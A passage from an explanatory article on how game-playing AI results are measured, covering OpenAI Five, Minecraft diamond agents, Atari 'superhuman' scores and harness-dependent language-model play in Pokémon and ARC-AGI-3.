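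The agent also played from numbers rather than the screen image, receiving about 16,000 of them describing units, health, items and terrain. A human player could find or estimate all of this, but only by clicking around the map and menus, while the agent got it all at once for every decision. Its reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, which is not unusually fast compared with about 250 for a typical person.

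### What beating the champions showed

OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 on April 13, 2019. The result is impressive, but a best-of-three match is weak statistical evidence, because a team would beat an equal opponent 2–0 a quarter of the time.

The public games a few days later better measure how reliable the agent was. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. The humans abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games it won, some right after choosing heroes. Without those games, the win rate is still 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times, so at least one team won more than once.

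These results justify the claim that the system played a restricted version of Dota 2 at or above the level of the best human teams, although those players had spent their careers preparing for the full game. The results also show that PPO, an existing algorithm, could learn strategies that play out over many minutes if it had enough experience, which many researchers had doubted.

The victory is much weaker evidence of how well the method would do on another game without similar preparation. Berner and colleagues hypothesise that the method will work for any two-team contest that can be simulated in parallel at large scale. Anyone who tried this would have to choose observations, reward weights and scripts for the new game, and then find the hyperparameters. OpenAI's team changed many hyperparameters by hand during training. Just before two exhibition matches in August 2018, they searched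 frantically for better learning rates, and then lost both matches. They concluded that human intuition under time pressure was a poor way to set hyperparameters.

The computation required also makes the result hard to repeat. By the match against OG, training had used about 770 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. This total counts only the processors that updated the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. Most of the rest was spent on running the games and choosing the agent's actions.

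### Diamonds in Minecraft with human videos

Minecraft is a game in which players explore a world made of blocks and turn what they collect into tools. Each new world is different, so an agent cannot memorise a route. To get a diamond, a player has to cut wood, make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a stone pickaxe, smelt iron in a furnace for an iron pickaxe, and then find a diamond deep underground. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes.

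*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) kept the controls that people use, a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second. To cut one log, a player must hold the attack button for 60 actions in a row. An agent that pressed it at random half the time would manage this about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. To make a tool, the agent had to open a menu and move items with the mouse.

Baker and colleagues found that an agent starting from random behaviour learned almost nothing under these conditions, so they taught theirs from human play first:

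1. They recorded 1,962 hours of play by paid contractors, along with the keys and mouse movements.
2. They trained a model on these recordings to infer a player's actions from the surrounding video frames, and used it to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet.
3. They trained an agent to imitate the labelled videos, and then to imitate a subset that showed the start of new games.
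4. They improved the agent with reinforcement learning on 10-minute games, using rewards for 15 kinds of item.

The designers set the rewards by working backwards through the recipe for a diamond pickaxe. Each type of basic wood or stone item was worth a total of 1 point, each type that needed coal 2, each type of iron item 4, and each type of diamond item 8. If the agent had to collect an item in bulk, they divided the points by the quantity, so each of 20 planks earned 1/20 of a point.

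Baker and colleagues rewarded only a limited quantity of most items, which avoids the endless laps in the bicycle example. But the quickest way to collect cobblestone was to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind, although the agent needed that table for its next tool. They call their reward "deceptive" in cases like this.

The final agent obtained a diamond in almost 20% of its 10-minute games and a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The rates for human players who were trying to make the pickaxe were 15% and 12%. The agent was about as good as these players at finding diamonds, but worse at making the pickaxe. Because of the cost, the team trained each version only once, so it is unclear how much these percentages would vary between training runs.

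Learning from human play made the exploration possible. With the same rewards, an agent that had learned only from the general videos reached the furnace but never smelted iron. An agent trained without a penalty for drifting from its original imitation of people never got past the first four items, apparently because it forgot skills before it could use them.

### DreamerV3 and the meaning of "from scratch"

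*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reported that DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft "from scratch without human data or ...". Like SimPLe, DreamerV3 trains inside a learned model of the game. The team used the same hyperparameters for Minecraft as for more than 150 other tasks.

All 10 DreamerV3 training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps. PPO, Rainbow and IMPALA found none, even though the team tuned Rainbow and IMPALA for this task. At the end of training, however, DreamerV3 obtained a diamond in only 0.4% of its games. The success of all 10 runs shows that the agent could discover a diamond, but not that it could get one reliably.

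Baker and colleagues had reported a far higher success rate, but the two teams' agents worked under very different conditions.

| | Video PreTraining | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human play used in training | about 70,000 hours of video, 1,962 hours with recorded actions | none |
| What the agent observes | screen image | smaller screen image, inventory counts, health, hunger and breath |
| Crafting | opens menus and moves items with the mouse | one ready-made action per recipe |
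| Breaking blocks | normal speed | faster than normal |
| Rewards | 15 kinds of item, worth more in later stages | 12 items, 1 point each, once per game |
| Length of a game | 10 minutes | up to 30 minutes |
| Play during reinforcement learning | 16.8 billion frames (about 27 years) | 100 million frames (about 58 days) |
| Games with a diamond | almost 20% | 0.4% |

"From scratch" meant that DreamerV3 started with a randomly initialised network, saw no human play, and did not practise on a sequence of easier tasks. These are differences from Video PreTraining. DreamerV3 also needed much less computation. It trained for about nine days on one processor, while Baker and colleagues used 720 processors for nine days in the imitation stage alone.

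The phrase did not cover the changes to the game. Hafner and colleagues sped up block breaking, as an earlier OpenAI project had, because an agent that picks its actions partly at random struggles to hold down a key for long. This removed the obstacle that had made it almost impossible for Baker and colleagues' agent to get even one log without human videos. The version of the benchmark that Hafner's team used already included crafting actions, which replaced a long series of mouse movements with a single choice. The team also made each jump command last long enough to work, and let a game continue after the agent broke diamond ore so that it could pick up the diamond.

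The "from scratch" result also relied on human knowledge about how to get a diamond. The 12 rewards mark the main steps, from the first log to the iron pickaxe and the diamond. They matter a great deal because DreamerV3 discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, so a reward one minute away keeps only 2.7% of its value and one 20 minutes away is worth practically nothing. With a reward only for the diamond, an agent at the start of a game would have had almost no reason to cut wood.

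These milestone rewards are also not potential-based, since no later penalty offsets them. The diamond is worth 1 point of 12, the same as the wooden pickaxe, so an agent can score well without finding a diamond. DreamerV3's average score of 9.1 was only 2 points above IMPALA's 7.1.

Hafner and colleagues took the 12 milestones from an existing competition but changed the size of the rewards. They disclosed their changes to the game and tested the other algorithms under the same conditions, so the comparison is good evidence that DreamerV3 is the better learner in this environment. Hafner told Scientific American in April 2025 (*This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*) that the diamond test had been an afterthought, which is some evidence that the team did not design the algorithm around Minecraft. The result is stronger evidence for a general learning method than OpenAI Five's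 victory, but it does not show that the method could find diamonds under the normal rules.

The news report also said that DreamerV3 needed about nine days of continuous play to find a diamond. In the preprint, nine days is the computing time for a full run. The agent played 64 copies of the game at once, so a full run included about 58 days of play.

Dreamer 4, a later system from members of the same team, is the first agent to obtain diamonds "purely from offline data", according to Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. It learned from about 2,500 hours of play that the Video PreTraining project's contractors had recorded, including their mouse and keyboard actions, and practised inside its learned model instead of in the game. DreamerV3 had used no human play but needed a lot of practice in a simplified Minecraft, so the two systems achieved their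 firsts on different tasks.

### Curricula made by hand

A curriculum orders an agent's training tasks to help it learn, usually from easy to hard. OpenAI Five's training included several hand-made curricula. One involved Roshan, a powerful monster in Dota 2 that guards the Aegis. Early in training, the agents always lost to Roshan and learned to stay away, so the team randomized its health in each game. Roshan was then sometimes weak enough for inexperienced agents to kill, so they could learn that fighting it was worthwhile.

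The team also varied the heroes' starting strength, the line-ups and the items, partly to encourage exploration and partly to prepare the agent for human opponents with unfamiliar strategies. The team saw that the agents tended to move as a group of five, which won fights but left resources elsewhere on the map uncollected, so it assigned heroes to areas and penalised them for leaving. A later test found that this had provided little benefit. Without that test, the assignments would have looked necessary.

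The project also amounted to an accidental curriculum. The team began with a simpler version of the game and added heroes, items and controls over 10 months, carrying the trained network over from one version to the next. They did this for practical reasons, not because they thought it was the best order for learning.

Afterwards, they trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. It took two months and about 150 petaflop/s-days, a fifth of the original computation, and won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. The gradual approach was therefore unnecessary for learning the final game and may have held the first agent back. But Rerun used observations, rewards and hyperparameters that the team had worked out over the previous 10 months, so its computation figure leaves out much of the work behind it.

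The order of training still mattered for one item, Divine Rapier. This powerful weapon falls to the ground when its owner dies, so the enemy can take it. The first agent encountered it late in training and had no trouble. When it was available from the start, the new agents began using it and their skill fell, but they kept improving when the researchers banned it. Berner and colleagues suspect that the weapon made rewards too unpredictable for agents that had not yet learned to share them fully.

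### Automatic level design

Some researchers let an algorithm choose the training tasks, so that nobody has to design a curriculum for each game. OpenAI did this in Minecraft in 2021, in the project from which DreamerV3 later took its faster block breaking. The curriculum favoured items for which the agent's success rate was changing quickly, since a changing rate is a sign that the agent is learning.

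A related approach, unsupervised environment design, chooses or generates whole levels, such as mazes with different walls. Many of its methods aim for levels with high regret:

regret = best possible return on the level − the agent's return.

Regret is zero both on levels the agent has mastered and on levels nobody can solve, so high-regret levels are ones where the agent has something to learn. The best possible return is usually unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate regret from the agent's own results.

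Rutherford and colleagues tested these estimates in *No Regrets* (2024) and found that they tracked the agent's success rate rather than regret, so the methods spent much of their training on levels the agent could already solve. On a new robot-navigation task, established methods did not outperform training on plain random levels.

Their replacement estimates how often the agent succeeds on each of many random levels, p, and favours levels with a high value of

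p(1 − p).

They call this quantity learnability. It is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. It falls to 0.09 when the agent succeeds 90% of the time, and to 0 when it always succeeds or always fails. In mazes and robot navigation, training on levels with high learnability beat the earlier methods.

Comparing against random levels is a useful check because designers usually put much of the engineering into defining a random level, for example by choosing the maze's size and number of walls. An algorithm that only matches random selection adds nothing to those choices. The learnability formula also requires a clear success or failure, which a maze provides but a game scored in points does not.

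Foster and Foerster (2025) later used the same rule to pick mathematics problems for language models to practise on, and reported consistently better training across two algorithms and two datasets. Foerster also worked on the 2024 study, so this is not independent confirmation, but it suggests that the rule is not specific to mazes and robots.

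## Superhuman Atari scores and tests on changed games

When researchers call an Atari agent "superhuman", they usually mean that its human-normalised score is above 100%, so it outscored one games tester. This is a weaker result than that of OpenAI Five, which beat the best human team at a restricted version of Dota 2. Other researchers have since compared Atari agents with much stronger players and tested whether the agents still play well when the game is changed.

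### World records as the reference

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, treated the usual human reference, a tester's score, as a beginner's score. They found registered world records for 58 of the 61 games they studied. On the usual scale, where random play scores 0% and the tester scores 100%, the median world record is about 4,400%, while Rainbow's median was about 200%.

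They replaced the tester's score with the record:

(agent score − random score) / (record score − random score).

On this scale, Rainbow's published scores have a median of 4.2%, and they beat the record in only two games.

The record is a harsh reference because it is the best single game anyone has registered, often after hours of play, whereas an agent's score is an average over many games. Most expert players would also average far below 100%. In games that a good player can continue indefinitely, the record measures endurance as much as skill, so 4.2% does not mean that Rainbow had 4.2% of an expert's ability. Still, the comparison shows that an agent can beat the tester and remain far below the best human scores.

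### How long a game may last

Most papers of the time stopped every game after 30 minutes, while Machado and colleagues stopped them after 5. In Atlantis and Enduro, a trained agent never dies, so its score grows almost in proportion to time and is about six times as high under the longer limit. Time limits also hide differences between strong agents. Rainbow and two of its contemporaries, Ape-X and IQN, had nearly identical scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because all three were still playing when time ran out.

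Toromanoff and colleagues also doubted PPO's published Atlantis score of 2,311,815, which they thought impossible within a 30-minute limit. The 2025 re-run by Hundal and colleagues supports them, since OpenAI's PPO code came close to that score only without the limit.

Removing the time limit does not work, because emulator bugs can keep a game from ending. Battle Zone, for example, sometimes freezes, and 20 hours of random actions will not end the game. Toromanoff and colleagues' protocol, SABER (Standardized Atari Benchmark for general Reinforcement learning), therefore ends a game only after five minutes without any reward, or after 100 hours. It otherwise largely follows Machado and colleagues, with sticky actions, no life-loss signal and all 18 joystick actions. The same rules apply in training and testing. Researchers report the average of 100 consecutive training games at fixed points,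 such as 200 million frames, instead of the agent's best result.

The table shows how the rules change the results for the 58 games with records. Rainbow-IQN, the team's own agent, combines Rainbow with IQN.

| Agent | Rules | Time limit | Median | Mean | Games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | as published | 30 minutes | 4.20% | 24.10% | 2 |
| Rainbow | stricter rules | 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
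| Rainbow | stricter rules | 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| Rainbow | stricter rules | none (SABER) | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |
| Rainbow-IQN | stricter rules | none (SABER) | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

With the same 30-minute limit, the stricter rules lowered Rainbow's median by 1.59 percentage points. That is almost as large as the gap of about 1.8 points between DQN and Rainbow under matched rules, which reflects the six improvements Rainbow adds to DQN. Some of the drop may come from the team's use of its own Rainbow implementation and a single seed for most games.

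Toromanoff and colleagues also looked at how the agents played. In Bowling, the agent learned to avoid strikes and spares. The game gives one large reward for a strike, which clipping reduces to 1, so knocking pins down one at a time earned more clipped reward. In River Raid, the agent shot fuel containers for points instead of collecting them, which would have let it play longer. In Bank Heist, it collected the same reappearing bonus until time ran out.

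### Agent57

*Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented a DeepMind agent that beat the usual human reference in all 57 standard games. The agent was based on an earlier one called Never Give Up, which adds a bonus for novelty to the game's reward. The researchers trained 32 related policies at once, each with its own weight on the bonus and its own discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.9999. At 15 decisions per second, a discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to planning about 7 seconds ahead, and 0.9999 to about 11 minutes.

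At the start of each game, a separate selection algorithm chooses one of the 32 policies, favouring those that have recently scored well. In Skiing, it soon settled on the longest planning horizon. In other games, such as Gravitar, it began with exploratory, short-sighted policies and later moved to far-sighted ones. A fixed discount factor of 0.9999 had brought an earlier agent, R2D2, to about human level in Skiing but made it unstable across the other games.

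Agent57 therefore tunes these two settings for each game during its own training, using the same procedure everywhere, so nobody has to study a new game first. This handles per-environment tuning better than a search that isn't reflected in the final score, because the play used to try settings counts towards the agent's training.

The table compares Agent57 with MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model. The percentages are human-normalised scores.

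| | Agent57 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| Games above the human reference | 57 | 51 |
| Median score | 1,933% | 2,382% |
| Mean score | 4,766% | 5,662% |
| 5th percentile (the weakest games) | 117% | 0.03% |

MuZero has the higher median and mean, but it learned almost nothing in its worst games. Agent57's claim depends on having no such failures, and the last row matters more than the median when judging a claim of generality.

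Still, the human reference is much harder to beat in some games than in others. In Skiing, random play scores −17,098, the human reference is −4,337 and the best possible score is −3,272, so perfect play would earn a normalised score of only 108%. In Beam Rider, MuZero scored 27,469%. Beating the reference in every game therefore requires near-perfect play in Skiing but only a modest performance in Beam Rider. Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the reference may underestimate what people can do.

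The Agent57 team also tested under easier rules than SABER's. Agent57 used all 18 actions and no life-loss signal, but it played without sticky actions and with a 30-minute limit. For each game, the team averaged six runs and reported the peak of that average during training, which tends to inflate a noisy learner's score. These results do not suggest that Agent57 merely memorised action sequences, but the test conditions do not rule it out.

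Agent57 also needed an enormous amount of play. It passed the human reference in 51 games within 5 billion frames, but it took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play, to do so in Skiing. A successor called MEME needed far less play. According to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Agent57 scored 2,777 in Asterix after 1 billion frames and 763,477 after 90 billion, while MEME scored 769,804 after 1 billion.

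### Held-out games and developer-aware generalisation

Agent57's designers knew all 57 games and tested each of their additions on ten of the hardest. Few researchers had kept up Bellemare and colleagues' practice of tuning on some games and testing on others, and even teams that favored it followed it only in part. Toromanoff and colleagues chose one setting of Rainbow-IQN by trying four values on five games. They excluded those five from the 14 games they ran with extra seeds, but included them in the headline medians.

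Strict separation would still leave a gap, because the designer of an Atari agent knows what the held-out games are like. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, separates two meanings of generalisation:

- System-centric generalisation is the ability of a system to handle situations that it has not met itself.
- Developer-aware generalisation is its ability to handle situations that neither it nor its developer has met.

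Suppose an engineer studies 1,000 photographs and writes fixed rules for telling cats from dogs. The program itself has never processed the photographs, so its success on them would count as generalisation under the system-centric measure, but not under the developer-aware measure, because the engineer used knowledge of the photographs to write the rules. Chollet notes that the two measures are the same if the developer is counted as part of the system.

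Chollet argues that experimenters can give a program skill at a known task through built-in knowledge or training data. As an example of the second, he describes a program that stores past situations with a suitable action for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. Given unlimited recorded play, this program could master any video game, but it could handle almost nothing unlike its records. He therefore doubts that a set of many known games, such as the ALE, measures a different kind of ability from a single game.

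Chollet accepts that task scores are the right measure when the task is the goal. His standard applies to claims about general ability, and it is hard to meet because a test is no longer hidden once developers have seen it. He also overstates the weakness of OpenAI Five. He calls it "very brittle" because ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably within days of its public release, but it won nearly all of its public games.

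### Atari games with small changes

One easy way to approach the developer-aware standard is to alter a game that an agent has mastered. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced software that does this for the Arcade Learning Environment. The scores of PPO-trained agents fell markedly on every variation tested, while people's scores rose on all but the Boxing variation.

Agents could score lower on changed games simply because the changes make the games harder. Delfosse and colleagues therefore concentrated on simplifications in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). They took agents that had learned the original games with several algorithms and tested them on about 30 variations meant to be no harder. The agents' scores fell sharply. About 130 people also played a subset of the games to check that the changes really were simplifications.

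The human results for three of these games show what the check can establish. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Game and variation | Random play, original | Random play, changed | People, original | People, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar, "paint roller player" | 1.6 | 1.3 | 115 (46–220) | 360 (52–930) |
| Asterix, "obelix" | 219 | 2,063 | 1,358 (458–2,462) | 20,384 (4,624–39,712) |
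| Bank Heist, "two police cars" | 13 | 0 | 269 (98–506) | 242 (72–470) |

People clearly scored higher on the changed game only in Asterix, and some of that gain reflects a change in the scoring, since random play also earned nine times as much. People's scores went from about 6 times the random score to about 10 times. In the other two games the intervals overlap heavily. These rows are stronger evidence that people can cope with the changes than that the changes make the games easier. When an agent's score collapses, the relevant comparison is whether people can cope with the same changes.

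The paper's title claims more than its scores support. IMPALA, one of the algorithms tested, stayed above the human level on average even in the changed games. The people in the study were also ordinary players, who averaged 269 in Bank Heist, compared with 753 for the usual human reference. The study's result is about how much an agent's score drops when its game changes, and that score can drop a lot and still be higher than a casual player's.

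Another objection is that people draw on a lifetime of experience when they play. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that Atari's designers relied on this, because players know without any reward that they should climb ladders and avoid skulls. An agent that has seen only one version of a game has had no way to learn which details matter. This explains the drop, but a claim that a network has learned to play Amidar still implies that it can cope with a different-looking character.

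The drop shows less about the learning algorithms, because *HackAtari* also reports that agents can learn the altered games when they train on them. The agents fail to carry over what they learned from one version to the next.

### A robot with a joystick

In the usual Atari set-up, the game waits while the agent decides. In *Physical Atari* (2026), Javed, Modayil and colleagues removed this pause. Their robot uses three motors to move an ordinary Atari joystick and press its button, while a camera films a small screen running the game at 60 frames per second. The parts cost less than $1,000.

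The system takes roughly 165 milliseconds to move the joystick in response to a change on the screen, about the same as a typical person. This delay lasts ten frames of the game and excludes the time a neural network needs to choose an action. An agent trained in the usual simulator has never encountered such a delay.

The team ran one learning algorithm with the same hyperparameters on Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. Each run lasted five and a half hours, or about 1.2 million frames, which is three times the Atari 100k limit and less than 1% of DQN's 200 million. They repeated every game four or five times, for about 145 hours of play without human intervention, and the agent improved in all six games.

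The set-up still includes some help, though none of it is specific to one game. The software uses markers around the game screen to locate the picture and two more to read the reward, which can only be −1, 0 or 1. Javed and colleagues measured average reward per step instead of game scores, so the results show that the robot learns, but not how well it plays by human standards.

They then saved the policies after six hours of learning and tested each one on the robot that had learned it and on another robot and joystick built to the same design. All six policies did worse on the second robot. The drop was largest in games that need precise timing. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball.

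The learning algorithm, not an engineer, had fitted the policies to one robot, including small differences in how its motors moved. When the team let the agent keep learning on the new robot, in Pong and Kangaroo, it regained some of its performance. They conclude that robots should keep learning after deployment. The follow-up covered only two games with two or three runs each, so it gives little idea of how long a full recovery would take.

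### One setting across many benchmarks

The best evidence for general progress comes from algorithms that keep the same hyperparameters across very different benchmarks, which was once unusual. Rainbow, designed for Atari, and TD3, designed for simulated robots, both learn action values from stored experience. Yet TD3's learning rate is 16 times Rainbow's, and TD3 collects 1,000 random steps before learning, while Rainbow collects 20,000.

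Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 with one configuration on more than 150 tasks. Besides Minecraft, they included these benchmarks, most of which had their own specialised algorithms:

| Benchmark | Tasks | DreamerV3's result |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, 200 million frames | 57 | above MuZero, Rainbow and IQN |
| Atari 100k | 26 | below EfficientZero, above the other methods compared |
| ProcGen, games with randomised levels | 16 | level with PPG, above Rainbow |
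| DMLab, 3D worlds | 30 | above IMPALA and R2D2+, with a tenth of their play |
| Robot control from joint readings | 18 | above D4PG, DMPO and MPO |
| Robot control from images | 20 | above DrQ-v2 and CURL |
| BSuite, small diagnostic tests | 23 | above Bootstrapped DQN |

The Atari runs used sticky actions. Atari 100k was the only benchmark in the table where a specialist stayed ahead. That specialist, EfficientZero, benefited from settings that change during training and from resetting levels early to see more varied situations.

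A single configuration works partly because DreamerV3 adapts to the size of the numbers it meets. Instead of clipping rewards as DQN does, it relies on a function that compresses large numbers without making them equal:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1).

The symlog function turns 1 into 0.7, 1,000 into 6.9 and a million into 13.8. DreamerV3 applies it to numerical observations and predicts rewards on a matching scale. It also divides returns by their typical range when that range is large, so that one fixed weight on exploration suits every task. In tests on 14 tasks, each technique was critical for some tasks and made little difference to others. A team working on one benchmark might well have left out several.

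DreamerV3 looks less general in another team's comparison. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) introduced MR.Q and tested it with one set of hyperparameters on 118 environments: 5 Gym robot tasks, 28 DeepMind Control Suite tasks with joint readings, the same 28 with images, and 57 Atari games with sticky actions. They ran ten seeds and used the recommended default settings for every competing algorithm.

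MR.Q trains a network to turn each situation and action into a list of numbers from which it can predict the next situation, the reward and whether the episode ends. It does not practise in a learned simulator. The part that estimates returns works from the list of numbers, so it needs no adjustment for images or joint readings. Only the first stage of the network differs between the two kinds of input.

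MR.Q came first on both versions of the Control Suite and finished slightly behind TD7, a specialist method, on the Gym robots. On Atari, after 10 million frames, it beat PPO, DQN and Rainbow but lost to DreamerV3, whose network has 40 times as many parameters. DreamerV3 did worse than TD3 on the Gym robots and failed to learn the Control Suite's dog and humanoid tasks. Hafner and colleagues had reported record results on 18 tasks from that suite, so even a broad set of tests can miss large weaknesses.

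Fujimoto and colleagues also showed that tuning on one benchmark would have misled them. Training the reward prediction in a simpler way raised the Gym score by 0.10 (on a scale where TD3 scores 1) but cut the human-normalised Atari score by 0.79. Predicting one step ahead instead of five raised the Gym score by 0.07 and cut the Atari score by 0.33. The Gym gains are small, and the first is within the margin of error, but a designer who looked only at Gym would have had no reason to keep the original reward training or the five-step prediction.

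These results are strong but incomplete evidence of developer-aware generalisation. One setting that works on 118 or 150 tasks cannot be fitted closely to any of them, which answers most of the objections to per-environment tuning. But the designers knew the benchmarks and could choose the setting that did best overall. DreamerV3's Minecraft run comes closer to the standard, because each run took too many resources for extensive tuning to be practical and the team used its defaults, although they also simplified the game. MR.Q's designers say it cannot yet handle tasks where rewards are hard to find or where the agent has to remember what it can no longer see.

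Hyperparameters that are shared across benchmarks can still change from one version of an algorithm to the next. MR.Q's successor, MRS.Q, adds planning and also uses one set of hyperparameters across its benchmarks, all of which are simulated robots. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the changes from MR.Q, which include raising the weight on predicting the next situation from 1 to 20 and the number of value networks from 2 to 10.

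## Language-model agents: harnesses in Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3

A language model can play a game it has never trained on through a harness, which is software that describes the game to the model and turns its replies into button presses. The harness determines what the model observes, which tools it can use and how much it remembers between moves. DQN's preprocessing involved the same kinds of decisions, such as how many frames to stack and skip. But that preprocessing shaped weeks of training, while a harness usually leaves the model's weights unchanged. A harness can also contain far more game-specific knowledge than any Atari preprocessing did, up to a complete solution.

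### Two Pokémon streams

In February 2025, Anthropic began streaming its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red, a long role-playing game in which the player must find a way through towns and caves and beat eight gym leaders. In Anthropic's tests, an earlier Claude model had failed to leave the house where the game begins, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had beaten three gym leaders. About a month later, Joel Zhang, a developer with no ties to Google, began streaming Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, which is nearly the same game.

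Claude's harness supplied screenshots, some values from the console's memory, a file of notes that the model could edit, and a tool that walked the player's character to a chosen spot on the screen. Gemini's harness supplied much more. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes a text map of every area the model had explored, with each tile labelled from the console's memory, because the model had trouble reading the Game Boy screen from pixels. Two helper agents, copies of Gemini with their own instructions, planned routes and solved boulder puzzles. Another copy regularly criticised the main model's play.

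In April 2025, people online called Gemini the better player because it had reached Lavender Town while Claude was stuck in Mount Moon, a cave much earlier in the game. TechCrunch pointed out that Gemini had a map. A model without one has to work out from a picture which tiles are walls and which trees it can cut down. Joel Zhang, who ran the Gemini stream, asked viewers not to treat it as a benchmark because the two models had different tools and different information. A fair comparison would have required running both models more than once in the same harness.

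Gemini finished the game in May 2025 after 813 hours, but Zhang had kept changing the harness during the run. Zhang also acknowledged giving one direct hint, that Gemini had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key because of a bug in the game. A second run, which used the finished harness from the start, took 406.5 hours. The difference suggests how much the harness mattered, though some of it could be luck.

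A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, with much less help. Its harness gave it only vision, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). This supports the view that Zhang's map and tile data made up for a weakness in 2025 models that better models no longer have. It is weaker evidence that a model can work out an unfamiliar game, because players have written Pokémon guides for decades and language models train on text from the internet.

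### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on games that have no guides. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation's in-house studio made the 135 small puzzle games. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and it can use up to five keys, press an undo button and click on a cell. The game changes only when the agent acts. The agent isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to discover both by playing.

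Each ARC-AGI-3 game has several levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural conventions, such as green meaning "go". They also checked that random play would rarely succeed and that each game was different enough from the others. To test how different two games were, they asked whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs.

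Anyone can play the 25 public games, which are deliberately easier. The foundation keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its annual competition. Most of the hidden games' mechanics do not appear in the public ones. This separation is stricter than any in Atari research, where every designer knew all the games.

### Squaring the number of actions

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs. For each level,

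level score = (human actions / agent actions)²,

with the ratio capped at 1.15. If the human reference is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, the level score is (10/100)², or 1%.

| Agent's actions compared with the human's | Level score |
|---|---|
| Same number | 100% |
| 1.5 times as many | 44% |
| 2 times as many | 25% |
| 3 times as many | 11% |
| 5 times as many | 4% |
| 10 times as many | 1% |

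The last row is only illustrative for the official leaderboard, where testers stop an agent once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level.

A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, with later levels counting for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. An agent that matches the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. An agent that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many actions as the human scores only 25%. The measure therefore rewards quick understanding more than eventual success, as its designers intended. It also magnifies the effect of anything that makes an agent waste actions, including a poor harness.

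A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is well above an ordinary person's. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for inclusion if at least two of them solved it completely. The human reference on each level is roughly the median player among those who finished it, so people who gave up do not lower the standard. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that some people solved each one. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's gameplay logs that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games. Atari's human reference, by contrast, was one tester whom many later agents beat easily.

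Only moves in the game count as actions, not reasoning or tool calls. An agent can therefore write its own copy of a game as a computer program, try thousands of moves there and play only the best ones in the real game. Many of the most successful harnesses do this.

### The harness test

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on the semi-private games, 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. The models had no tools and received a short prompt telling them that they were playing a game and should try to win.

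The foundation chose this bare set-up to measure developer-aware generalisation, or how well a system handles a problem that its developers did not prepare it for. *ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two kinds of preparation. A designer can fit a system to particular public games, as the foundation demonstrated with a harness that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. A designer can also fit a system to the benchmark as a whole, for example by training on many imitation games or writing strategies for this type of puzzle. The official leaderboard excludes public-game scores and tries to discount both kinds of preparation.

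Hiding the games does not fully solve the problem, because a developer can prepare for a benchmark without knowing its test items. The foundation suspects this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which used static grid puzzles. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark.

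To measure what a harness could add, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

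The 97.1% score shows that the model could read the grid and send valid moves, so neither of these held it back. The foundation also concludes that a harness's performance on games its designers have seen does not carry over to games they have not, but the two examples only partly support this. The harness did carry over to TR87, which was not one of the three games the researchers worked with. It failed on another unfamiliar game, but the score there was 0% in both conditions, so we can't tell whether the model or the harness was at fault. The examples better support the claim that the harness transferred unreliably, which is still a good reason to keep its score separate from the model's.

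### Public scores near 100%

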